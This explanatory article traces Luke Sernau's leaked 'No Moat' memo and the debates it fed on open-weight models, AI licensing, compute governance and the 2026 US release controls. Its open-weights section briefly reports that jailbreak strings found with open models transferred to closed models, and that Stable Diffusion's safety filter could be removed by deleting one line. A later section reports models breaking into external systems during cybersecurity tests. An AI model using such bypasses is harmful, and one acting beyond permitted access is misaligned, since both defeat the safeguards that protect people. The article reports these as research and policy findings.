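# Luke Sernau's "No Moat" Memo in Debates over Open-Weight AI and Regulation

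## What the memo said about open models and control

Luke Sernau, a senior software engineer at Google, wrote "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI" for his colleagues in spring 2023. He argued that AI models anyone can download would overtake those of Google and of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. A moat is a lasting advantage that protects a company from competitors. Fortune's *A senior Google engineer just referenced Warren Buffett’s decades-old economic moat theory* (2023) traced this usage to the investor Warren Buffett. The memo, which leaked in May 2023, was business advice, but it touched on whether the companies that build AI can control how people use it, and policy writers have since drawn opposite lessons from it.

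A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not its training data and code are public. Sernau used the term "open source", which many people contest. According to *The AI Community Building the Future?* (2024), models that companies promote as open source are typically open-weight at most. Outsiders can use a closed model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, only through its developer's service. A frontier lab is a company that trains models at or near the highest capability of the day, as Google and OpenAI did then and do now.

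### How the memo came out

Sernau posted the document on an internal Google system in early April 2023. Employees shared it thousands of times over the following weeks, according to a single unnamed insider quoted in Bloomberg's *‘We have no secret sauce’* (Love, Metz and Alba, 2023). An anonymous person then put the text on a public Discord server and gave the consulting firm SemiAnalysis permission to republish it. SemiAnalysis did so on 4 May, adding that it had verified the document and removed links to internal pages. It described the author only as a researcher at Google, but Bloomberg had named Sernau by the next day. He did not answer Bloomberg's request for comment, and Google's spokesperson would not discuss the content. The closing timeline in the leaked text has an entry for 15 April, so this cannot be exactly the version Sernau posted at the start of the month.

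SemiAnalysis published the memo as *Google “We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI”* under the byline of Patel and Ahmad (2023), and papers such as *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) and *Is Open Source the Future of AI?* (2025) list it under those two names. A reader who follows the citation could easily take the memo for the opinion of two outside analysts, who disagreed with it. *The AI Community Building the Future?* attributes to the memo a quoted phrase about open source out-competing Google and OpenAI, but the phrase is much closer to SemiAnalysis's subheading than to anything Sernau wrote.

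### From a leak to cheap adaptation

Sernau's argument starts with LLaMA, a family of language models that Meta announced on 24 February 2023 in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion weights. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) reported in *LLaMA* that the 13-billion version beat OpenAI's GPT-3, a model more than ten times as large, on most benchmarks and could run on a single graphics processor (GPU). Meta offered the weights under a noncommercial research licence and approved applicants case by case "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse" (*Introducing LLaMA*, 2023).

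The screening lasted about a week. On 3 March someone uploaded a torrent of the model to the forum 4chan (Computing, *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*), and Meta could no longer recall it. *Meta’s large language model leak awakens debate* (Guzman, 2023) describes the immediate argument between researchers who wanted outsiders to be able to inspect such systems and critics who feared what bad actors would do with them. In June two US senators, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, wrote to Meta's chief executive, complaining that anyone in the world could now have the model "without monitoring or oversight" (letter reproduced in *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, Senator Josh Hawley's office, 2023). The senators were writing about the same leak as the memo, though they did not mention it.

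Sernau was interested in how fast outsiders went to work. According to his timeline, a developer had LLaMA running on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer, by 12 March, though too slowly to be useful. The next day, Stanford researchers released Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, and the programmer Eric Wang showed how to do the same training within hours on one consumer graphics card. By 18 March, another developer had compressed the model enough to run at a practical speed on a MacBook.

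Wang's version used the technique on which much of the memo rests. Fine-tuning is further training that adapts an existing model, at far less cost than training a new one, but in its ordinary form it still adjusts every weight. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, found a way around this, which they named low-rank adaptation. They freeze the original weights and train only a small set of added numbers. Where the model has a weight matrix W, the adapted model uses

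W + BA

in which B is a tall, thin matrix and A a short, wide one. Training changes B and A and leaves W alone.

The saving is easy to work out. Take a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, a size that occurs in the smallest LLaMA model. It holds 16,777,216 numbers, and ordinary fine-tuning would adjust all of them. Now let B have 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Their product is again 4,096 by 4,096, so it can be added to W entry by entry, but it can only combine eight independent patterns of change. That is what "rank 8" means. By the formula in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023), the count of trained numbers is the rank times the sum of inputs and outputs:

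8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536

This is 256 times fewer than before. The smallest LLaMA has 32 layers, and adapting two such matrices in each layer would require training about 4.2 million numbers, compared with 6.7 billion in the whole model.

When Hu and colleagues used LoRA on GPT-3, they cut the number of trained parameters about 10,000-fold, but training still needed about a third of the memory and ran only about 25% faster, because every example must still pass through the whole frozen model. A hobbyist could fine-tune LLaMA on a laptop largely because LLaMA was small to begin with. The resulting file did shrink 10,000-fold, from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, which matters for control because people can share the file without sharing the model. Sernau concluded that LoRA updates were independent of Meta's licence, though using one still requires a copy of the original weights.

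### Why small models were supposed to win

Cheap adaptation alone would produce many variants of one modest model. For open models to defeat Google, improvements also had to add up, and Sernau held that they do. One person trains LLaMA to follow instructions, another adds dialogue, and a third adds reasoning or tool use. Although each update has low rank, their sum can have a higher rank. In the example above, at least 512 updates of rank 8 would be needed for the total change to be as general as ordinary fine-tuning, so what he described is mathematically possible. Whether updates by strangers combine without degrading one another is an empirical question, and the memo offers no measurements.

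Sernau argued that a company that trains a giant model from scratch discards the improvements people have made to the old one. People who keep improving a small model keep those gains and can try a new idea every day. After enough rounds, he argued, the small model makes up for its disadvantage in size. He wrote that outsiders were doing things with $100 and a model of 13 billion weights that Google found hard with $10 million and 540 billion weights.

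He supported this with figures. A LoRA update cost about $100 for the most popular model sizes. Vicuna, a chatbot that university researchers made by fine-tuning LLaMA, cost about $300 to train. A chart in the memo, adapted from the Vicuna announcement, scores models on a scale where ChatGPT gets 100%. Willison (2023), in *Leaked Google document*, read the values off the chart as 68% for LLaMA, 76% for Alpaca two weeks later, 92% for Vicuna one week after that, and 93% for Google's own chatbot, Bard. Sernau added the labels marking the weeks.

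The picture is striking but weak evidence. GPT-4, another language model, assigned the grades. The Vicuna Team (2023) described the exercise as "fun and non-scientific", and Sernau wrote that "the evaluation method is suspect" while maintaining that Vicuna was materially better than earlier variants.

Koala, a chatbot from Berkeley with a reported training cost of $100, gave Sernau better evidence because people judged its answers. In more than half of the comparisons, they either preferred Koala to ChatGPT or had no preference, though Sernau acknowledged that ChatGPT kept a slight edge. In a similar test, people preferred Open Assistant, a volunteer project, 48.3% of the time and ChatGPT 51.7%. These results support the claim that by April 2023 ordinary users could hardly tell the difference in casual conversation. They are much weaker evidence about hard problems, where a pleasant answer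 may be wrong.

Some open models learned from ChatGPT itself. The Vicuna researchers trained their model on ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. Koala's training data also focused on dialogue with closed models such as ChatGPT, as AIhub's *Koala* (2023) explains. Sernau reasonably took the Vicuna case as a sign that OpenAI could not enforce its restrictions. But he also predicted in the memo that open models would surpass ChatGPT, and a model that learns by copying ChatGPT may come close without ever surpassing it.

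The prices also leave out the largest expense, which was training the base model. Vicuna's $300 covered only the last step. Touvron and colleagues reported that the underlying 13-billion-parameter model took 135,168 GPU-hours to train, which would cost about 450 times as much at an assumed dollar per hour. They estimated that developing the whole LLaMA family used 2,048 high-end GPUs for about five months. The "third faction" that Sernau saw overtaking the big companies was therefore using a model that Meta had paid to develop and a method, LoRA, that came from Microsoft. Sernau recognized at least the reliance on Meta, since he called it the one clear winner. But he thought this reliance was temporary, and pointed to Cerebras, a chip company that had trained models from scratch and released them in March. Those models let outsiders work without LLaMA, but outsiders still largely depended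 on companies with large computers.

### Control as "a fiction"

Two short passages in the memo are of most interest to people who write about governance. Near the beginning, Sernau listed problems that Google still considered open but that he thought outsiders had dealt with. One was responsible release, which means releasing a model without enabling its misuse. He described this problem as "obviated" rather than solved, because whole websites already offered image models with no restrictions and text was "not far behind". Later he wrote that Google and OpenAI kept their models behind their own services to control how people used them. "But this control is a fiction," he wrote, because anyone with an unsanctioned purpose could use one of the free models instead.

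This holds only for purposes that the free models serve well enough. A spammer in 2023 could do without ChatGPT, but a company's refusal was a real obstacle for someone who needed an ability that only the best closed model had. How much control is left therefore depends on how far open-weight models trail and on which abilities are dangerous. The memo covers only the first point, with its chatbot comparisons and its judgement that Google's lead in quality was slight and shrinking fast.

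Sernau also observed that individuals worry less than corporations about licences, by which he meant Meta's terms of use, because nobody will go to the trouble of prosecuting them. In debates on AI policy, licensing usually means requiring developers to get government permission to train or release certain models. A related idea is compute governance, which is overseeing AI through the chips and computation needed to train it. The memo discusses neither policy, but it is relevant to both because anyone monitoring chips would see very little sign of a fine-tuning run on one graphics card, whereas 2,048 GPUs running for months are hard to hide.

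Sernau's recommendations were for Google alone. He wanted the company to work with outside developers, give small models more attention and publish the weights of some of its own. He had in mind Chrome and Android, Google products that became platforms on which others build. This would mean giving up some control, which he considered inevitable: "We cannot hope to both drive innovation and control it." He proposed no law and did not ask whether the spread of unrestricted models was good for the public.

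### Early disagreement

Patel and Ahmad, who published the memo, were the first to reject its argument. "We do not agree with what is written below," they wrote above the text, adding that the other researchers they had asked did not agree either. They saved their reasons for a separate article for subscribers.

The next day, the Stanford laboratory Hazy Research (2023) accepted that the big companies' technical advantages were eroding, and thought they might have been overstated all along, but held that the advantages in business and resources "aren't going anywhere". On this view, Sernau could be right about the models but wrong that the companies had no moat. For example, the laboratory's writer routinely used ChatGPT but knew few people who had switched to Microsoft's Bing for search, whatever model it used.

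Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google's AI division, Google DeepMind, responded to the memo in a July 2023 interview with Nilay Patel of The Verge (not the Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis). In the interview, *Inside Google’s big AI shuffle*, Hassabis said he thought the memo was real and called it the sort of opinion that Google engineers often write up. He disagreed with its conclusions, though he had not read it in detail. On the commercial question, he said that Google and DeepMind had produced many of the field's breakthroughs and that he would bet on them to produce the next ones. This does not quite answer Sernau's complaint that Google could not keep its inventions to itself, because researchers leave for other companies and take what they know with them. Sernau had not denied that Google could invent things.

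Hassabis's second answer concerned safety. He said that people without the skill to build a powerful system can "certainly reconfigure a system that is out there". He called this worry "quite theoretical" so far, but expected it to grow as systems became more powerful. Both men agreed that outsiders can alter a model once they have it, but Sernau took this as a reason for Google to loosen its control, while Hassabis took it as a reason to think harder about who gets access.

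## The case against regulating AI through its leading developers

Hassabis's concern about who gets hold of powerful models assumes that someone can still control access to them. The security technologist Bruce Schneier and the computer scientist Jim Waldo thought it was already too late for that. In *Big Tech Isn't Prepared for A.I.'s Next Chapter* (2023), published in Slate on 30 May, less than four weeks after the memo leaked, they argued that governments could no longer control AI by regulating the large companies.

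### Too many developers in too many countries

Schneier and Waldo argued that training a new large model took tens of thousands of machines and millions of dollars, but once Meta's LLaMA was in circulation, people could customize it on a mid-priced laptop in a few hours. They added that the results were nearly as good as those of the huge models, and often good enough. Their argument also depends on this second claim, because governments have little reason to worry about who can build models that aren't very capable.

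If both premises hold, many people can do significant AI development. They live under different laws, and many work out of curiosity or for pleasure, so regulators cannot rely on the threat of lost profits. When someone misuses the software, there is often no company to take responsibility. Schneier and Waldo concluded that governments could not dictate what research and development people do, but could offer incentives, such as hackathons and rewards for useful applications. They wrote that governments could also regulate how people use AI, though "only for those who pay attention to the law". A law against fraud, for instance, applies regardless of which model the fraudster used.

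The memo appears late in the article, as a sign that Google, Microsoft and Meta were not ready for the change, and the argument does not depend on it. Schneier and Waldo also overstated the memo when they wrote that it concluded open-source developers had "an overwhelming lead". Sernau did write that outsiders were "lapping" Google, but he also thought Google's models were still slightly better.

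They conceded that open source "isn’t very good at original innovations" and is mainly good at building on what others have started. Most of the models they listed were built on LLaMA. This leaves a gap in the argument, because a government that cannot supervise thousands of people altering a model might still supervise the company that trains the original and decides whether to publish it.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two Princeton computer scientists, filled part of this gap in 2023 without citing the memo. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, they argued that training would become too cheap to police. Their example was Falcon, then one of the most capable open models, which was trained on 384 GPUs for 60 days, or about 553,000 GPU-hours. At the cloud prices they quote, $1.44 to $4.10 an hour, that would cost $0.8 million to $2.3 million, and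 they put it below $1 million because bulk buyers pay less. They also noted that the cost of training an image classifier to a given standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. If language models followed the same path, one that cost $100 million to train would cost about $2.3 million seven years later.

Kapoor and Narayanan concluded that a licensing rule would need ever more intrusive surveillance of data centres and would gain a few years at most. Those years could still be valuable, depending on how people used them. The cost is also falling for a fixed level of performance, so each year's most capable models can stay expensive even as the previous year's become cheap. Regulators could then keep track of the newest systems while losing track of older ones.

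The liberal political site Daily Kos had gone further on 5 May 2023, the day after SemiAnalysis published the memo, arguing that the memo showed nobody could slow AI development any longer. In late March, more than 1,000 experts had signed an open letter asking all AI labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Daily Kos considered the letter futile because the labs were now "anyone, anywhere". The writer found this alarming, noting that mass shootings happened in the United States about once a day, whereas nobody had used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and that one big reason was that far more people can fire a gun.

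The memo is poor evidence for this conclusion. The letter called for a pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and the hobbyists in Sernau's timeline were adapting much weaker models. The pause would not have affected them, so their activity cannot show that it would have failed. It would have been pointless only if small improvements to small models eventually added up to something better than the big companies could build, which Sernau roughly predicted but did not demonstrate.

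### A licence as a moat

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee on 16 May 2023, twelve days after SemiAnalysis published the memo. Christina Montgomery of IBM and the academic Gary Marcus also testified, according to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023). When Senator John Kennedy asked Altman what he would do, he proposed a new federal agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke those licences, Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence* reports. He also wanted developers to test models before release, according to DW's *ChatGPT chief urges AI regulation in US Senate testimony*. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called for similar measures shortly afterwards, according to Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer*.

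The following week, Mike Masnick connected the testimony to the memo in *Sam Altman Wants The Government To Build Him A Moat*, published on Techdirt, the technology blog he runs. He argued that established companies often welcome regulation once they are big enough to fear newcomers, because they can afford lawyers and paperwork that small competitors cannot. Sernau had just argued in the memo that OpenAI had no lasting advantage over open-source developers, so Masnick read Altman's proposal as a request for Congress to supply the advantage that the technology did not. He thought OpenAI was seeking regulatory capture from the start, meaning rules that serve the firms they are meant to restrain.

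This is an inference from motive. Masnick had no statement by Altman to support it, and wrote that Altman would never admit it publicly. The memo shows what one Google engineer thought of OpenAI's position, not what OpenAI itself thought, and nothing suggests that it prompted Altman's proposal. Americans for Prosperity, a free-market advocacy group, had made the same accusation in the week of the hearing, in *Congress should not create Sam Altman’s regulatory moat for AI*, without mentioning the memo.

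Altman's defenders could reply that he had asked for scrutiny of his own company. GeekWire's *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls for incredible scrutiny of major AI tech companies* reported him as saying that oversight should focus on the few companies able to train the largest models. A threshold for regulation would spare hobbyists with laptops. Americans for Prosperity objected that a threshold also discourages start-ups from growing past it, since compliance costs begin there. The memo strengthens this objection. If open models overtook ChatGPT, as Sernau predicted, they would cross any capability threshold that ChatGPT crossed, and the volunteers who made them would need a licence. A threshold based on training computation might miss these models because they were small.

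Clem Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, objected particularly to requiring licences for training. He wrote in a tweet that they would "further concentrate power in the hands of a few". Requiring a licence to train a model, rather than only to sell one, would prevent an unlicensed university from building a model to study or publish. Delangue also had a commercial interest, since his company depends on other people releasing models.

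### Whether both objections can be true

Opponents of licensing often say that it cannot work and that it would hand the industry to a few companies. Kapoor and Narayanan made both claims in one article, writing that malicious developers could ignore a licensing rule and that only a handful of companies would be able to develop the best AI under it. In their strongest forms, these claims contradict each other. If the law cannot reach open developers, they will keep competing with OpenAI, and a licence will not protect it from them.

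Weaker versions of the two claims are compatible. A licensing rule could give large developers a moat by keeping paying customers from going elsewhere, and still fail to keep dangerous models away from people who would misuse them. Suppose a hundred groups could build a model above the licensing threshold. Five are large companies, sixty are start-ups and universities that obey the law but cannot afford a licence, and thirty-five are anonymous or abroad. The rule would stop only the sixty. A hospital is unlikely to buy software from an anonymous uploader, so the five large companies would lose most of their serious domestic rivals, but a fraudster could use the anonymous upload as easily as before.

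*AI Licensing and the Thing About Moats*, a blog post that cites the memo, comes close to this view. It says that moats never really stopped an invading army but "sure did keep out a lot of plebes", and argues that licensing keeps out the domestic competitors who respect it and leaves foreign competitors who ignore it free of American competition.

Licensing would still only partly protect leading developers from competition. Requiring a licence to train models would not stop a hospital from downloading weights published by a reputable foreign company. To shut out that competition, the government would also have to restrict the use or distribution of unlicensed weights, and the more it succeeded, the weaker the objection that regulation is futile would become. Opponents of licensing can therefore argue both that it shields leading developers and that it is futile only if they moderate each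 claim.

How much the remaining thirty-five groups matter depends on the kind of danger. If one reckless developer is enough to cause a catastrophe, removing sixty law-abiding ones achieves little. If harm grows with the number of people who handle a capable model carelessly, removing those sixty does some good, though developers who comply with a licensing law are probably not the most careless.

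Altman's motives do not settle whether licensing is a good idea. An article that Masnick quotes at length describes the proposal as "not, on its face, a bad idea", though it warns that the proposal could be self-serving. Groups with no AI products to protect also supported licensing. The Future of Life Institute, which organized the pause letter, and Encode Justice, a youth advocacy group, backed a tiered federal scheme in *AI Licensing for a Better Future*. The scheme resembled a proposal by Senators Blumenthal and Hawley, who had written to Meta about the LLaMA leak. Brookings thought that licensing alone was not enough. A company's interest in a rule is a good reason to look closely at who sets the threshold and what compliance costs a small developer, but it does not show that the danger is imaginary.

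### From Altman's reversal to the measures of 2026

Two years later, Altman argued against government approval. At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on 8 May 2025, the chairman, Ted Cruz, asked how harmful a "heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process" would be. "I think that would be disastrous," Altman answered, according to the transcript in Lima-Strong (2025), *Transcript*. He said that if rules held American companies back, people would use a better product from somewhere else. Smith, who had also called for licensing in 2023, agreed. Cruz had worded his question to invite that answer, but in 2023 Altman had proposed licensing combined with testing before release, which is a form of prior approval. When Senator Brian Schatz asked whether self-regulation was sufficient, Altman said no and that "some policy is good", but that he had grown more afraid of policy going too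 far.

The reversal poses a problem for Masnick's reading. If OpenAI had wanted a licence to protect it from open models, it had at least as much reason to want one in 2025, when a senator at the hearing raised the popularity of Chinese open models such as DeepSeek. Altman promised in response that OpenAI would release its own open model that summer. Defenders of Masnick's reading could answer that OpenAI's interests had changed, because a licence that binds only American companies would not protect it from Chinese ones. That may be right, but if self-interest can explain both the request for a licence and the rejection of one, it is hard to say what evidence would count against the explanation.

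In June 2026 the US government began to exercise much of the control that Altman had first proposed and then opposed, without a new agency or law. In April, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had announced that its Mythos model was very good at hacking. President Trump responded in early June with an executive order that called for a voluntary framework for testing such models before release. The order, as quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

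On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence to give any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, access to Mythos 5 or its sister model Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers (Khawam, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, 2026). Both models returned on 1 July. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. It said that it did not want this to become the "long-term default" (RANE, *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing*, 2026). Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a general release.

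Adam Conner, the technology policy lead at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls this a de facto licensing system. He accepts that no single step created one, but argues that the government now in effect decides what standards a model must meet, who may use it early and when the public gets it, and that companies saw what happened to Anthropic. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, reached much the same conclusion on the day OpenAI announced its limited release. The White House disagrees. An official told CNBC that the government does not approve private companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), ChinaTechNews' repost of the CNBC report.

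### Open-weight models in the 2026 measures

All the known interventions have affected closed models. Mythos 5, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 were available only through their developers' services, so Anthropic could withdraw two of them from everyone at once. The voluntary framework, which officials showed to companies on 4 August, applies only to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. It also provides that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after their release, according to sources in Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

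That exemption may not last. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials told companies at the same meetings that they were considering adding open-weight models. On 13 August, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) covered reports that the White House was preparing to add them. Outsiders cannot easily check what happened next because the administration has kept the framework secret. In mid-October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that there was still no public answer on which models the framework covers.

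As they stood in August, the rules burdened OpenAI and Anthropic and left their open competitors alone, which was close to the opposite of the moat that Masnick had described. RANE, a risk-intelligence firm, warned that they could hand Chinese rivals a victory. The complaint that the rules favour large closed developers over small ones is stronger. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, pointed out that the big companies had read the rules, while the government had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reported that much of the industry did not know the thresholds or who was on the list of "trusted partners" with early access. Small companies cannot prepare for tests they have not seen. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank,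 raised the older worry that government licensing could become a "competitive moat" in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*.

Schneier and Waldo were right that regulating the large players would leave much of the field untouched, but they underestimated what it could still do. One directive cut off every customer in the world from a leading company's newest models. It could not do the same for weights already on other people's computers, and a voluntary framework has little influence over a foreign developer that wants nothing from Washington. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," the policy adviser Joseph Hoefer said of two Chinese model families in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models if the government applies them at the right chokepoints. The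 developer is no longer a chokepoint once the weights are public.

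## The case for overseeing large training runs and the release of weights

Some readers who already feared fast AI progress found the memo frightening and wanted more regulation because of it. They worried that if hobbyists could get strong results from small, carefully chosen datasets, dangerous abilities would spread far beyond a few companies. If Google took Sernau's advice and published its own models, the whole field might speed up. These readers thought people worried about AI had paid too much attention to the big companies and too little to open developers. One remedy they considered was to make developers liable when others misuse their models.

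Others objected that liability would achieve little, because many of the people adapting models were anonymous or had too little money to be worth suing. They also doubted that the open models were as good as the memo implied. People who tried Vicuna found it fine for short conversations, but open models were generally much worse than ChatGPT at writing code. Some welcomed the spread of models because many more people could now study how they fail and how to make them safer. Others replied that most hobbyists would rather make a model more capable, and that a defender has to close every security hole because an attacker needs only one.

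The most useful objection was that catastrophic abilities probably depend on the quality of the original model, which hobbyists do little to change. If so, the important decisions are what large developers train and whether they release the weights.

### Cheap to adapt, expensive to advance

A similar point is central to *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, by Elizabeth Seger of the Centre for the Governance of AI and 21 colleagues. They thought publishing weights greatly helps outsiders adapt a model to new uses, but helps them much less to build a more capable one. In 2023, the computation to train a new frontier model cost $10 million to $100 million, and they cited a projection of $1 billion to $10 billion within years. Good training text was running short, and the leading labs employed most of the specialists. They therefore expected advances at the frontier to come "nearly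 exclusively" from those labs. They credited open-source communities with LoRA, but its actual origin at Microsoft, if anything, supports their argument.

Their own figures also show that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls quickly, which limits this argument, as Kapoor and Narayanan stressed too. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, but by September 2022 an equally powerful model would in theory have cost $450,000 to train. Seger and colleagues wrote about "highly capable" models instead of "frontier" ones because a model can remain dangerous after better ones appear.

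Their second premise is that nobody can undo a release. Once the weights are public, each user decides whether to install a fix, and safety updates often remove something the user wanted. Safeguards can also be easy to remove; anyone could disable the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an image model, by deleting one line of code. Adding a dangerous ability by fine-tuning is harder because it takes suitable data and some expertise.

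Open weights can even help people attack closed models. Researchers used Vicuna and Meta's Llama 2 to find strings of characters that make a model obey harmful requests, and the same strings worked on GPT-4, Bard and Claude.

Seger and colleagues wanted developers to assess each highly capable model before release, though they did not claim that any existing model was too dangerous to publish. Testers would be free to fine-tune the model as a malicious user might. If the risks outweighed the benefits, the developer could instead give vetted researchers access. They thought governments would probably have to enforce this, perhaps through liability or licensing, but warned that companies might use safety as an excuse to gain an advantage over competitors.

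### Who gains from an open model

Seger and colleagues cite the memo to support the claim that open release can strengthen the company that publishes a model, not as evidence that dangerous abilities will spread. Outsiders improve the model for free, the company builds their best ideas into its products, and it can hire people who already know its tools. This reflects Sernau's view accurately, since he had called Meta the one clear winner from the LLaMA leak.

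Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, use the memo similarly, calling it a "fulcrum" of public discussion about whether newcomers could challenge the leading companies. Korinek also co-wrote the Seger report, so the two papers are not independent readings. Vipra and Korinek accept that a company can entrench itself by dominating the open-source ecosystem, but reject the memo's claim that Google and OpenAI faced no significant barriers to entry.

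Their main reason is that training a model is a large fixed cost, while each answer costs little to produce. If training costs $100 million, it adds ten cents to the cost of each answer for a company that sells a billion answers, and a tenth of a cent for one that sells a hundred billion. A newcomer with few customers cannot match the lower figure. They thought the cost of computation would not keep competitors from building models of 2023 quality for long, but would keep them from building larger ones. So they expected only a few companies to produce the most advanced models, and intense competition among producers of less advanced ones, the kind Sernau's hobbyists were working on.

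This supports the objection to Schneier and Waldo that a government could still supervise the company that made the original model. That company profits from other people's work on the model, so it also has some reason to stay on good terms with the government.

### What an overseer of chips could see

The costs of one model show where compute governance can work. Meta reported that training Llama-2-70B, the largest of the models it released in July 2023, took 1,720,320 GPU-hours. Seger and colleagues assumed that each hour cost Meta between $1 and $2:

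1,720,320 × $1 ≈ $1.7 million

1,720,320 × $2 ≈ $3.4 million

Anyone who downloads the finished model can run it on two GPUs rented at about $2 an hour each. At that rate, the money spent on training would pay for running one copy continuously for 49 to 98 years.

A separate estimate in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) is consistent with this. It puts the whole Llama 2 series at 3.3 million GPU-hours and about $6 million, at $1.80 an hour. At that price, the largest model alone comes to $3.1 million. Vipra and Korinek point out that such estimates usually leave out trial runs, so developing the model cost more.

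For an overseer, how concentrated the computation is matters more than how much it costs. To finish 1.7 million GPU-hours in five weeks, a developer needs about 2,000 GPUs working together, and the chip seller or data centre owner will almost certainly notice. A job on two GPUs looks like any other small rental. Using a popular model may take more computation in total than training it, but that computation is spread over many machines and many months, so it is as hard to detect as cheap fine-tuning.

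Compute governance therefore lets a government monitor the original training run well, but shows it almost nothing of what people do with the weights afterwards. To influence later use, the government has to act before the weights are published, for example by requiring tests. Even then, it relies on the developer to keep the weights secure. Seger and colleagues expected leaks like LLaMA's to be frequent because the files are small enough to share easily.

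Some laws already set thresholds for training computation. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and its duties for such models have applied since August 2025. In the United States, President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report runs above 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California used the same figure in a law signed in September 2025. Llama-2-70B would have fallen below both thresholds. Each GPU Meta used can perform at most about 312 trillion operations a second in the usual training format, so the run cannot have exceeded 1.9 × 10²⁴ operations, about a fifth of the European threshold.

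### Compared with what?

Kapoor and colleagues agree that developers cannot recall released weights or monitor how people use them. But they would judge a release by its marginal risk, the harm it adds beyond what closed models and existing tools already make possible, rather than by every harm someone could do with the model. For example, a model that explains how a virus works adds little risk if the same explanation is on Wikipedia.

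"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" proposes a way to estimate marginal risk. An analyst first identifies a particular threat and who might carry it out, then asks how serious the threat is without open models, how well existing defences work, what evidence shows that open models make it worse, and how easily defenders could adapt. Finally, the analyst states what remains uncertain. The paper checks seven studies of misuse against these steps and finds six incomplete, including the discussion of cyberattacks by Seger and colleagues. According to the paper, this does not make the studies wrong, only insufficient to show a higher marginal risk. By the same reasoning, an incomplete study cannot show that the risk is low.

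They examined two cases. They thought open models added little risk in the automated search for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the same models. They found the added risk considerable for fake sexual images of real people, and saw no easy defence. Users had fine-tuned open image models to depict particular people, the models ran on ordinary laptops, and victims had already suffered.

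The first of these results is now dated. In February 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious actors had used open models to automate the search for flaws, though they expected their assessment to change as models improved. By July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that some of their advanced models broke into external systems during cybersecurity tests, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*. Those models were closed, but an open model with similar skills would need a new assessment.

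They also wanted the benefits counted. With the weights, a hospital can run a model without sending patient data to another company, and a scientist can repeat an experiment on a model that a closed developer would have withdrawn by then. More people also get to decide what a model may do. These benefits are limited because weights alone do not reveal the training data, and open models do little to reduce the power of the few companies that supply the chips. The framework has no method for weighing benefits against risks and cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of, so it does not determine whether a model should be released.

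Sernau made a rough marginal-risk argument when he wrote that the problem of responsible release was "obviated". If people can already get unrestricted models, one more model of the same quality gives a wrongdoer almost nothing new. The argument fails for a much stronger model. Suppose the existing unrestricted models can help with 30 of 100 harmful tasks. Another model that helps with the same 30 adds very little risk, even if those tasks are alarming. A much stronger model might help with those and 30 more, and the additional tasks may well be the most harmful.

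Small steps are harder to judge. Ten releases that each add three tasks would also bring the total to 60, yet each developer could truthfully say that its own release changed little. A regulator that compared each model only with the previous one would miss the total increase. It could instead compare each model with a fixed earlier baseline, but it would then have to explain to the tenth developer why it was blocking a model only slightly better than what people already have.

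### The dispute of July and August 2026

The argument became urgent again on 16 July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. The model beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of front-end coding, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). Moonshot planned to publish the weights on 27 July. US officials accused the company of training K3 on Fable 5's answers, a practice known as distillation. Moonshot denied it, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta*. Some officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models.

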